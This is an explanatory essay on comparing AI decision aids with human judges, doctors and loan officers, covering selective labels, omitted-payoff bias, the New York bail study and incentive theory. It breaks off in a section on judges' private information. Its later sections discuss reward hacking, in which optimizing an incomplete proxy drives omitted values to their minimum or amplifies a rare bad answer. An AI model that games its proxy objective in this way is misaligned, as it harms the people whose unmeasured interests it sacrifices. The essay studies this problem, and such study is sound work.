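# Judging AI Decision Aids Against Humans Who May Pursue Unmeasured Legitimate Objectives

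## What is being compared when an AI is said to beat a human decision maker?

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction or recommendation for a decision the person makes. A judge may consult one before jailing a defendant until trial, a loan officer before approving a loan, and a doctor before ordering a test. Researchers have compared formulas and algorithms with human experts since the 1920s, and the formulas have mostly matched or outperformed the experts. These comparisons use a measured target, which is the recorded outcome that developers train the system on or evaluators score it by, such as missed court dates or loan defaults.

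A person can fall short on the measured target for different reasons. A judge who releases a defendant who then skips court may have misjudged the risk, or may have knowingly accepted it to keep the defendant from losing a job while in jail. The court would do well to rely more on the algorithm if the judge misjudged the risk, but otherwise doing so would sacrifice something the judge was arguably right to weigh. The scores don't show which happened, and psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all worked on telling the two apart. Much of their work starts from bail.

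### Prediction, decision and payoff

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The prediction is a probability, such as a 30 percent chance that the defendant will miss court. The decision is whether to release or detain. The payoff is everything that makes the decision better or worse, measured or not, with each part weighted by how much it matters. Release can lead to a missed hearing or a new crime, while detention takes away the defendant's freedom, strains their family, worsens their later job prospects and costs the public around $30,000 per person per year, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017).

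A decision requires a payoff as well as a prediction. Suppose the only harms are *c*, from jailing someone, and *m*, from a missed court date, and that jail rules out the missed date. Detention is then worthwhile when the probability *p* of a missed date satisfies *p* × *m* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*m*. A judge who thinks a missed date is twice as bad as jail should detain when the risk is above 50 percent, while a judge who thinks it is five times as bad should detain when the risk is above 20 percent. If a defendant's risk is 30 percent, the first judge releases and the second detains, even though they agree about the risk.

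An algorithm's accuracy alone settles little about whether it would improve decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a court that releases half of its defendants. Even a superb algorithm could not improve on judges who already separate the riskier half from the safer half perfectly, but a weak one could improve on judges who release people at random. The improvement depends on how the algorithm's ranking of defendants compares with the judges' own ranking, and court files record only whom the judges released.

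### Four reasons for a lower score

One reason a person may score worse than an algorithm is that they make prediction mistakes, which are choices based on a wrong estimate of the outcome. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an example in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, on the Blog of the APA, in which judges treat a high-risk defendant as safe because the current charge is minor. Inconsistency from case to case also counts as a prediction mistake. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, cite a finding that judges in Louisiana give sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team has an upset loss.

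Private information is a less obvious candidate. It consists of facts that the human sees but the data do not record, such as a defendant's demeanor at the hearing. Knowing more ought to help the judge, so private information can produce a lower score only when the evaluator mishandles it. Suppose a judge jails a man who has just muttered that he will leave the state, and the algorithm would have released him. An evaluator who has only the man's age and record assumes that he would have behaved like similar men whom judges released, and credits the algorithm with a safe release.

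Human decision makers may also have different aims. A judge may give a shorter sentence than the risk of reoffending alone would suggest because the defendant shows remorse. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that remorse is a proper consideration at sentencing, along with society's sense of just deserts.

The last reason is that the person faces a constraint the algorithm does not. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that in New Hampshire, an arrest for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order can make a defendant ineligible for release, whatever the judge thinks of the risk. A full jail puts pressure on judges to release defendants instead.

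All four can look the same in the data. Suppose a judge released a defendant with a predicted risk of 60 percent. The judge may have overlooked a string of missed hearings in the file, or seen a reliable employer in the courtroom who promised to bring the defendant back. The defendant may have had small children at home, or there may have been no cell free that night. A researcher's spreadsheet would show the same "released" entry in each case, but the decision was a prediction mistake only if the judge overlooked the missed hearings.

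### Selective labels

Before asking why the human scored worse, we have to establish that the human did score worse, which is hard. In the New York City data that Kleinberg and colleagues used, judges released 73.6 percent of defendants before their cases ended. Nobody knows whether the other 26.4 percent would have come to court, because they were in jail. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). "Label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome, and the labels are selective because they exist only for cases that the human decided one way.

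Selective labels distort both training and evaluation. A model trained only on released defendants learns how people behave *given that a judge thought them safe enough to release*, which may differ from how defendants behave in general. The distortion in evaluation is lopsided. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in very small loans. Repayment records could be used to check who was right when loan officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but not when the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because no loan had been made.

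Suppose judges jail 264 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would jail the same number but free 100 whom the judges jailed and jail 100 whom they freed. Researchers can count the missed court dates that jailing the second group would have prevented, because the judges freed those defendants. They can't observe how many the first group would have missed if freed, so releasing that group might have added no missed court dates, or 100. D'Amour, explaining a statistical framework by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that without further assumptions the range of possible answers widens in direct proportion to the share of cases that the human refused and the AI would accept. An algorithm that often disagrees with people, and so might have the most to offer, is therefore also the hardest to evaluate.

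Researchers usually fill in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. This works if those characteristics capture everything about a defendant that bears on both release and risk. It fails when the judge has private information, as with the man who muttered about leaving the state. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally analyzes missing outcomes combined with private information. It derives only partial answers when the judge may see more than the algorithm does, and gets exact ones by assuming, among other things, that release is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the recorded characteristics. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem also arises outside courts, wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

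### Quasi-random assignment

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the missing outcomes for jailed defendants by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 percent of defendants and another releases 80 percent, and defendants are assigned to them at random. With 1,000 defendants each, the lenient judge jails 100 and the strict judge jails 200. Because the two caseloads are alike, the strict judge has in effect taken the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and jailed roughly 100 more. An algorithm can likewise pick the 100 it rates riskiest from those 900. The researchers can look up how many of those 100 missed court, because the lenient judge released them all. They then compare the result with the strict judge's actual record.

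The method needs comparable caseloads, but courts rarely assign cases by lottery. Researchers therefore look for quasi-random assignment, an allocation of cases to decision makers that is as good as random. In New York, the judge a defendant faced depended on who was working when the case came up. Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, such as Mondays in February 2009 at a given Brooklyn courthouse. Within these groups, they found no systematic relation between a judge's leniency and the average characteristics of the defendants. Yet the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer.

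Even when cases are randomly assigned, the method assumes that released defendants with the same predicted risk are equally risky in fact, whether a lenient or a strict judge released them. If lenient judges are better at reading a defendant's manner, the comparison credits the algorithm with some of their skill. Random assignment also leaves open what judges are aiming for. When a strict judge releases a likely absconder and jails someone who would almost certainly have come to court, the judge may have misjudged their risk of absconding, or may have been weighing something else, such as the violence of the alleged offense. The New York study had to examine that possibility separately.

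### Clinicians against formulas

The older tradition of comparing experts with statistical rules began in earnest with parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each parolee, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offenses, pointed to success or failure. Three prison psychiatrists, who made their own forecasts, were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail.

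The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In essentially all of them, the statistical formula did as well as the clinician or better. The book prompted many more studies, and Grove and Meehl later counted 136, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to business bankruptcy. They counted a study as favoring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favored the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a fuller report, put the formula's average advantage at about 10 percent. That advantage is modest, but a formula is usually cheaper, and in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more.

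Meehl restated the case with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in 1989. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl 1993) opened with a parole study from Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated inmates on their prospects and on their risk of new crime. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions and granted parole in 84.7 percent of them. About a quarter of the parolees failed over the next year. The interviewers' ratings predicted hardly anything, correlating at most .06 with any of the outcomes. A formula using offense type, past convictions and breaches of prison rules had a modest correlation of .22.

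But the follow-up covered only people whom the board had released, so nobody knows how the roughly 114 inmates it refused would have done. If the interviewers were good at spotting the worst risks, the data left out their most accurate judgments, and their ratings would predict less well among the people they had already judged acceptable. With so few refusals, this seems unlikely to explain the whole result, but nobody can check. Burgess's study has the same limitation, because all 3,000 of the men in it had been paroled.

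Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the early studies as a whole "largely ignored selective labels" and, to a lesser degree, omitted payoffs, the parts of the payoff that the measured target leaves out. A study might find that a rule predicts job performance better than a hiring manager does, but test the rule only on people the firm hired. That study has both defects, because it lacks performance data on rejected applicants and ignores the other qualities managers hire for.

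The objection that humans may be pursuing unmeasured goals applies to some studies more than others. When college counselors in the 1940s forecast the grades of incoming freshmen, their forecasts had no effect on the grades. When loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and got 74 percent right against a formula's 82 percent, they were not lending money and had no reason to aim for anything but accuracy. On tasks like these, the old finding that people combine information less accurately than a simple formula holds up well. It is doubtful whether the finding extends to parole boards and admissions committees, whose members were making decisions and may have had goals other than accurate prediction.

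### A diagnostic AI in 2026

Diagnosis is one of the safer areas for comparing AI with human decision makers. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, an AI tool that works through a case step by step as a doctor would. The tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives its score as 83 percent. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the tool also chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

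The headline comparison rests on two measures from a controlled simulation, the share of correct diagnoses and the estimated cost of the tests. Different aims do little to explain the physicians' lower share of correct diagnoses, because a doctor has no hidden reason to name the wrong disease. The gap is large, at more than two to one, though some of it may come from the setting, since a simulated case has no living patient to look at.

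The cost of tests, by contrast, reflects decisions, because doctors choose which tests to order. A doctor might order one more scan to rule out a rare and deadly condition. Most patients would be glad of it, but in the scoring it only raises the cost, because the diagnosis stays the same. Simulated patients also never recover, suffer a complication from a biopsy or ask to stop testing, and neither the diagnosis score nor the cost score measures any of these.

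## How can a better score on the measured target be a worse decision?

Decisions can improve on the measured target and get worse overall if improving the score means losing something that the target leaves out. Someone who looks only at the score will then prefer the wrong decision maker. This error, judging a decision maker by one part of the payoff when other parts also matter, is called omitted-payoff bias.

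### The missing term

Suppose the payoff has two parts. Let *M* be the measured part, such as the number of defendants who come to court, and *U* the unmeasured part, such as the number of children who still have their carer at home. If *w*<sub>M</sub> and *w*<sub>U</sub> are the weights that each part deserves, the payoff is

*V* = *w*<sub>M</sub> × *M* + *w*<sub>U</sub> × *U*.

To compare an algorithm with a judge, write Δ*M* for the algorithm's result on *M* minus the judge's, and Δ*U* for the same difference on *U*. The algorithm makes better decisions overall when

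*w*<sub>M</sub> × Δ*M* + *w*<sub>U</sub> × Δ*U* > 0.

If the algorithm does better on *M* and worse on *U*, it is better overall only if Δ*M* > (*w*<sub>U</sub>/*w*<sub>M</sub>) × |Δ*U*|. The gain in court appearances has to exceed the loss to children, converted into court appearances. An evaluator who has data only on *M* leaves out the *U* term, which is the omitted-payoff bias. This bias favors the algorithm when the judge does better on *U*, and favors the judge when the algorithm does.

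Omitted-payoff bias has a similar name to omitted-variable bias, a problem in causal research. If a researcher is estimating how much a scholarship raises graduation rates, and the winners were also more motivated, then without data on motivation the estimate credits the scholarship with some of motivation's effect. Kleinberg and colleagues write that the trouble in causal research comes from omitted variables related to the outcome, while in prediction it comes from omitted variables related to the payoff. A bail algorithm could have no data on defendants' children and still forecast missed court dates perfectly, since a good forecast doesn't require knowing why people miss court. But a court that followed even a perfect forecast could make bad decisions, because the forecast doesn't account for how jailing a parent affects the children.

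### Twenty-five jail places

Imagine a court with 100 defendants and 25 jail places. Fifty defendants have a 10 percent risk of missing court, and 25 have a 20 percent risk. The last 25 have a 32 percent risk, and each cares for a child, a fact the data do not record.

The judge jails the 20 percent group. Of the defendants who go free, we can expect 50 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.32 = 13 to miss court. The algorithm jails the riskiest defendants, who are the carers, so we can expect 50 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.20 = 10 to miss court. The algorithm does better on the measured target, with three fewer missed appearances, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

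The algorithm's list prevents three more missed appearances than the human's, but it jails 25 carers in place of 25 other people. Let *k* be the extra harm of jailing a carer rather than someone with no child to look after, measured in missed appearances. The algorithm's list is better only if 25 × *k* < 3, or *k* < 0.12. This 0.12 is the break-even weight, the value an omitted payoff must have for the human's choice to be as good as the AI's. The court would be jailing more than eight carers for each additional missed appearance it prevented. People may disagree about whether that is worth it, but they can answer without naming an exact value for *k*.

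The court's records fit two different judges. One cares only about court appearances and wrongly believes that the carers have a 15 percent risk, perhaps because they seem settled. The other knows that the risk is 32 percent and puts the extra harm of jailing a carer at 0.2. Both jail the 20 percent group instead of the carers, so their caseloads look identical afterward. The algorithm would help the first judge make better decisions, but the second would have to accept the extra harm of jailing carers in order to follow it.

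Some decisions combine a sincere concern for children with a mistaken estimate of risk. A judge who believes that the carers' risk is *r* jails the 20 percent group whenever *r* − *k* < 0.20. If the judge believes the risk is 25 percent and sets *k* at 0.10, the judge spares the carers, because 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. With the correct risk of 32 percent, the result would be 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22, and the judge would have jailed the carers. Sparing them is therefore a mistake by the judge's own standards.

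If the data recorded who has children, a researcher could see that the judge tends to release carers, but not why. The judge may simply think that carers are more likely to turn up in court.

The fixed number of jail places rules out one explanation, that the judge sets a high bar for jailing anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise made one of their main comparisons at the judges' own release rate, which avoids deciding how much jail is justified to prevent a given amount of crime. With equal numbers in jail, any harm that jail does equally to everyone cancels out, but the comparison is still affected by harm that falls on some defendants more than others, as with the carers.

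### When the better score can be trusted

An algorithm that does better on the measured target also does better on the whole payoff if it is at least as good on every other part. This holds whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the algorithm with judges on several outcomes, such as new arrests and violence as well as missed court dates. Ludwig and Mullainathan favor such checks and note that they are not yet standard. But the checks can cover only recorded outcomes. In the example, the algorithm could also do better on arrests and violence and still jail many carers.

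A better score on the measured target also means a better decision if both choices do equally well on the omitted objective. A judge may care a great deal about children, but if the judge's list and the algorithm's list contain equally many people who care for children, leaving children out of the comparison doesn't change which list is better.

Failing that, we may be able to put a limit on the loss. If everyone agrees that the extra harm of jailing a carer is at most 0.04 of a missed appearance, then the extra harm of jailing 25 carers equals at most one missed appearance, and the algorithm's gain of three outweighs it. The number of people affected can also set the limit. If only five of the 25 riskiest defendants care for a child, the break-even weight rises from 0.12 (3/25) to 0.6 (3/5).

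In that case, concern for children explains why the judge released five of the high-risk defendants, but not why the judge released the other 20. The court could have jailed those 20, who have no children, plus five from the 20 percent group. We could then expect 50 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.32 + 20 × 0.20 = 10.6 missed appearances, compared with 13 under the judge's decisions, and no carer would be in jail.

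### Why sentencing is more exposed than bail

In both bail and sentencing, a judge decides whether to lock someone up, and the risk of future misconduct matters. But bail decisions are supposed to depend only on what the defendant would do if released, and New York law narrows this to the risk of missing court. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the considerations that the measured target might omit are few and specific. A sentence is also meant to punish the offender and deter other people, and Ludwig and Mullainathan add personal culpability and the defendant's circumstances. A 70-year-old who planned and carried out a murder may be very unlikely to offend again. A tool scored on reoffending would favor a short sentence, which few people would consider a better decision.

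Prediction also gives a judge less of the information needed for sentencing than for bail. Jail prevents a missed court date with certainty, so a bail judge needs to know only how likely the defendant is to miss it. A sentencing judge would also want to know how many other people a longer sentence would deter, a causal effect that the defendant's risk score does not measure.

Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study that looks at judges' forecasts separately from their sentences. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Over the next 20 years, the correlation between these forecasts and what the defendants did was only about 0.2. Different aims cannot easily explain such a weak correlation, because the judges were stating a forecast. Judges may well predict badly at sentencing, but that doesn't show their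 sentences were wrong, because a sentence depends on much besides the forecast.

Courts nonetheless use algorithms in sentencing. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a count of 28 states that do so and another seven where at least one county does.

This problem is less likely in bail decisions, but the example of the carers shows that it can still arise. A strict reading of New York's rule would forbid the judge from considering the children. Comparing scores cannot settle whether that is right, because the question is which aims are legitimate.

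### A more accurate algorithm can do more harm

In the example, better technology makes the problem worse. Suppose an earlier, coarser algorithm can pick out the 50 riskier defendants but can't tell the 20 percent group from the 32 percent group. It fills the 25 places at random from those 50, so on average half of the people it jails are carers. The table compares it with the judge and the accurate algorithm, expressing all harms as an equivalent number of missed appearances.

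| Who chooses | Carers jailed | Expected missed appearances | Total cost if *k* = 0.04 | Total cost if *k* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Coarse algorithm | 12.5 | 11.5 | 12 | 14 |
| Accurate algorithm | 25 | 10 | 11 | 15 |

The accurate algorithm is better at finding high-risk people, who in this court are the carers. Each step up in accuracy improves the measured score at the same rate, however much extra harm jailing a carer does. But if the weight on that harm is above the break-even value of 0.12, each step makes things worse, and accuracy helps only when the weight is lower.

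### Paying for what can be measured

Economists had encountered this problem in wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a flat wage instead of paying for results. The existing explanation was that workers dislike the risk of pay that depends on luck, but that did not seem enough to explain why incentive pay was so rare. They answered that most jobs involve several tasks, and that paying for one draws attention away from the others.

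Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and students' speaking and writing. Testing can also lead teachers to cheat. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In the model, a teacher puts effort *t*<sub>1</sub> into basic skills and *t*<sub>2</sub> into higher-order thinking. The effort costs the teacher *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>) and is worth *B*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>) to the school. The school observes only a test score, which reflects *t*<sub>1</sub> plus some noise, and pays a fixed wage plus an amount *α* for each point. Even without a bonus, the teacher is willing to do some of both kinds of teaching. If the test is perfectly reliable, or the teacher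 doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay is

*α* = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub> × (*C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>).

Here *B*<sub>1</sub> is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and *B*<sub>2</sub> is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. The ratio *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub> comes from how the teacher's costs rise, and it equals the amount of *t*<sub>2</sub> the teacher gives up for each extra unit of *t*<sub>1</sub>. The formula therefore subtracts the unmeasured loss from the measured gain, as we did with the carers.

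Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth 1 to the school and displaces half an hour of other teaching, which is worth 2 per hour. Then *α* = 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The school should pay nothing for test scores, even though the test is accurate and the skills are valuable. If the other teaching were worth more than 2 per hour, the best rate would be negative. If the two kinds of teaching made each other easier, *C*<sub>12</sub> would be negative, and the school should pay more for scores than the tested skills alone would justify.

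In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result, a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The builder is willing to put in a certain amount of effort for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the builder divides it as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for speed, however small, the builder puts all the effort into speed, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. This result depends on effort moving freely from one task to the other, and on the unmeasured task being essential. With less extreme assumptions, the best contract in the model usually has a weaker bonus rather than none.

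Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to fast-food chains, where the people who run otherwise similar restaurants are paid very differently. Franchise holders pay the chain at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive based on profit or sales. The model can explain this difference, because a manager with a large sales bonus and no stake in the restaurant would neglect its long-term value. But Holmstrom and Milgrom were explaining facts already known, and other explanations could fit as well.

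*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying an AI system's reward as closely related to this problem of designing incentives. A flat wage works because teachers and builders will do some unmeasured work without extra pay, and a salaried judge is in a similar position. But an algorithm trained only on missed court dates is more like a builder paid only for speed, because nothing in its training favors letting a carer stay at home.

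### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze how bad the loss can get in an idealized world when a system keeps improving an incomplete objective. The world has *L* attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designers give the system a proxy, a stand-in objective that covers only some of the attributes. The system then raises the proxy step by step, as far as possible.

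They first show that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit:

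- Far enough in any direction, the world becomes either impossible or worse than any level of wellbeing we care to name. In technical terms, the set of states that are feasible and at least that good must be compact.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. For any level of wellbeing, however bad, there is some minimum for that attribute which is low enough for optimization to end below that level.

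If both conditions hold, the result applies to every incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it covers, and to every method of optimizing it. The first condition is natural when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses. It is also necessary, because without it a system can push at least one incomplete proxy as far as possible while wellbeing keeps returning to a decent level.

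Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and wellbeing, a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximize a proxy, revenue plus engagement, which starts at 2. The system may pass through the point where all four attributes equal 5. The total there is 20, the best possible, but the proxy is only 10 and can still rise. If no attribute can go below zero, the system stops at about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. The proxy has then risen to 14.1, but the total is also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

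In this version the loss is limited, because diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below zero. The loss in the bail example is limited too, because with 25 jail places the algorithm can jail at most 25 carers. A decision aid that recommends one of a few options in a fixed set of cases is therefore much less exposed to the theorem's worst case than a system that can keep changing its surroundings. A limited loss can still outweigh the gain, as the loss from jailing carers does whenever *k* is above 0.12.

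Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two situations in which gains on the proxy are real gains. In the first, the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. They regard this as hard to arrange, since the list of attributes to protect is presumably long and partly unknown. In the second, the changes are still small, the proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and the system wastes nothing. A trial of a new system may therefore show a real improvement and still be a poor guide to what happens after years of optimization, which is one argument for revising objectives as conditions change.

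### Later results on imperfect objectives

Leaving something out is only one way for an objective to go wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification that separates errors in weighting, in scope, and in how the objective represents what people want. Omitting a payoff can be seen as an extreme weighting error, since it gives the payoff a weight of zero.

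Theorists have since studied how common harmful proxies are. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behavior raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true objective is constant, and so ranks everything equally. An obvious exception is a proxy that ranks everything exactly as the true objective does. This result is broader than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's because it doesn't depend on scarce resources, but it is weaker in that it shows only that a harmful change exists, not that a system will find it or that the harm will be large.

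*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how optimizing a proxy can favor a bad answer. A language model gives one of three answers, two with probability 49 percent each and a bad one with probability 2 percent. The proxy scores the bad answer highest. Because that answer is rare, the proxy still correlates positively with true quality, and anyone checking it on ordinary outputs would find it informative. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*r*/*λ*), where *r* is its score and a smaller *λ* means harder optimization, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the bad answer scores 0.1 more than its nearest rival. With *λ* at 0.1, its share rises from 2 percent to at least 5 percent. With *λ* at 0.02, it rises to at least 75 percent.

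The error in the proxy can be small as well as rare. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a step toward the final goal, or move on. The final goal brings a large reward, but after reaching it the agent must go a long time without another. If the proxy gives even a slight reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent earns more proxy reward on average by staying there forever.

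*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies a proxy's errors by their effect on the true reward during training, and argues that some of them can help, which is a reason not to reject every flawed proxy. A subtle harmful error occurs when the proxy gives a middling score to a poor answer that the model already gives often. The model is then slow to move away from that answer, even though the proxy still ranks the best answer higher.

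*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact formula for one common training method, in which a system learns to imitate its own successful attempts. If developers define success by a proxy, the improvement on the true goal, as a multiple of what training on the true goal would have achieved, is the product of two numbers. One is the correlation between how much each action helps with the proxy and how much it helps with the true goal. The other is the square root of a ratio that compares how strongly the choice of action affects success under the two definitions. If the correlation is 0.5 and the ratio is 9, the product is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so training on the proxy improves performance on the true goal 1.5 times as much as training on the true goal would have. If the correlation is negative, training on the proxy makes performance on the true goal worse. The formula covers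 a single round of imitation, so it doesn't contradict the results about optimizing a proxy as far as possible.

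## How did the New York bail study test whether judges had other aims?

New York is one of a few states that ask bail judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues could therefore train an algorithm to predict missed court dates and compare it with judges who were supposed to predict the same thing. But judges may care about more than the law tells them to, so the researchers spent much of the study checking whether other aims could explain the algorithm's better results.

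### The cases and the algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues, who published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, started with 1,460,462 cases from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Many never reached a release decision, because the police had issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. The researchers removed these and some duplicates, which left 758,027 cases. For the 2017 working paper, they set aside 203,338 of those for a final check, so that they could not adjust the algorithm to fit them, and worked with the rest.

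The algorithm adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and each new tree concentrates on the cases the earlier trees predicted worst. The trees use about fifty variables, mostly about the current charge and criminal record. Age is the only demographic variable. The researchers did not give the algorithm the defendant's race, and they had no data on jobs or families.

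The judges had more information than the algorithm. They saw the defendant in person, and a local nonprofit gave them a release recommendation based on six questions, including whether the defendant had a full-time activity such as a job or school and whether the defendant expected anyone to come to court in support. The study therefore compares the algorithm with judges who already had a simple decision aid.

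Judges mostly agreed with the algorithm about defendants with low predicted risk, releasing over 90 percent of them, but disagreed about risky defendants. They released 48.5 percent of those whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those they released from this group, 56.3 percent missed court, compared with 15.2 percent of all released defendants. If the judges had been picking out people whose records made them look riskier than they were, far fewer of them should have missed court.

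### Starting from the most lenient judges

Judges might have released risky people because they set a high bar for jailing anyone. If so, the people they did jail should have been even riskier. The researchers could not test this using a single judge's caseload, but they could compare the people jailed by stricter and more lenient judges.

The researchers sorted the judges who heard comparable cases into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more of its defendants than the most lenient group did. If its judges had ranked defendants as the algorithm does, all the additional people jailed would have come from the riskiest 12 percent. Only a third did, and the rest came from across the range of predicted risk, including the low end.

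Jailing more people always prevents some missed court dates, even if a judge picks them at random. The researchers therefore compared each stricter group of judges with an algorithm that jailed the same number of additional people, choosing the riskiest defendants the most lenient judges had released. The table compares each group with the most lenient one.

| Group of judges | Additional defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates under the judges | Fall if the algorithm jails as many | Additional jailing the algorithm needs to match the judges (percentage points) |
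|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

The comparison would make the algorithm look better than it is if lenient judges were better than strict ones at spotting hidden risks. To check this, the researchers trained an algorithm only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict the risk posed by defendants whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden risks, these predictions would have been too low, but they were about right at every level of risk.

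A uniformly high bar for jail therefore can't explain the judges' choices. But the comparison can't rule out that judges raise or lower the bar for particular defendants for reasons unrelated to missing court. It also pools judges who may have different aims, so a group can look inconsistent even when each judge in it is consistent.

### Re-ranking every defendant

In the first comparison, the algorithm could only jail additional people. In the second, it ranked all the defendants in a test sample by predicted risk and released the safest ones, including some whom judges had jailed. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes for those jailed defendants using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records.

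The judges' decisions led to 11.3 missed court dates per 100 defendants, counting those in jail as missing none. If the algorithm jailed the same number of people, that figure would fall by 24.7 percent, to 8.5. The court could instead use the algorithm to jail roughly 42 percent fewer people, cutting the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 percent to about 15 percent, while keeping missed court dates at the judges' level. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missed court dates in New York, so its headline result of about 25 percent less crime means about 25 percent fewer missed court dates.

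The algorithm did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads. The researchers also trained a new algorithm on a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. Most of those counties ask judges to consider public safety too, so this algorithm predicted whether a defendant would either miss court or be arrested again. It could have reduced these failures by 18.8 percent without jailing more people, or jailed 24.5 percent fewer people without increasing failures.

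All of these gains assume that judges would always follow the algorithm. The researchers had no data on whether judges would, and they describe the results as the potential of a tool that judges could overrule. They also simulated a milder policy, in which the court warns judges who are about to release someone above a chosen level of risk. If judges followed every warning, jailing one more defendant in every 100 would cut missed court dates by nearly 5 percent.

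### What if the judges knew more?

The filled-in outcomes would be too favorable if judges knew things about the people they jailed that weren't in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos, which a judge can see.

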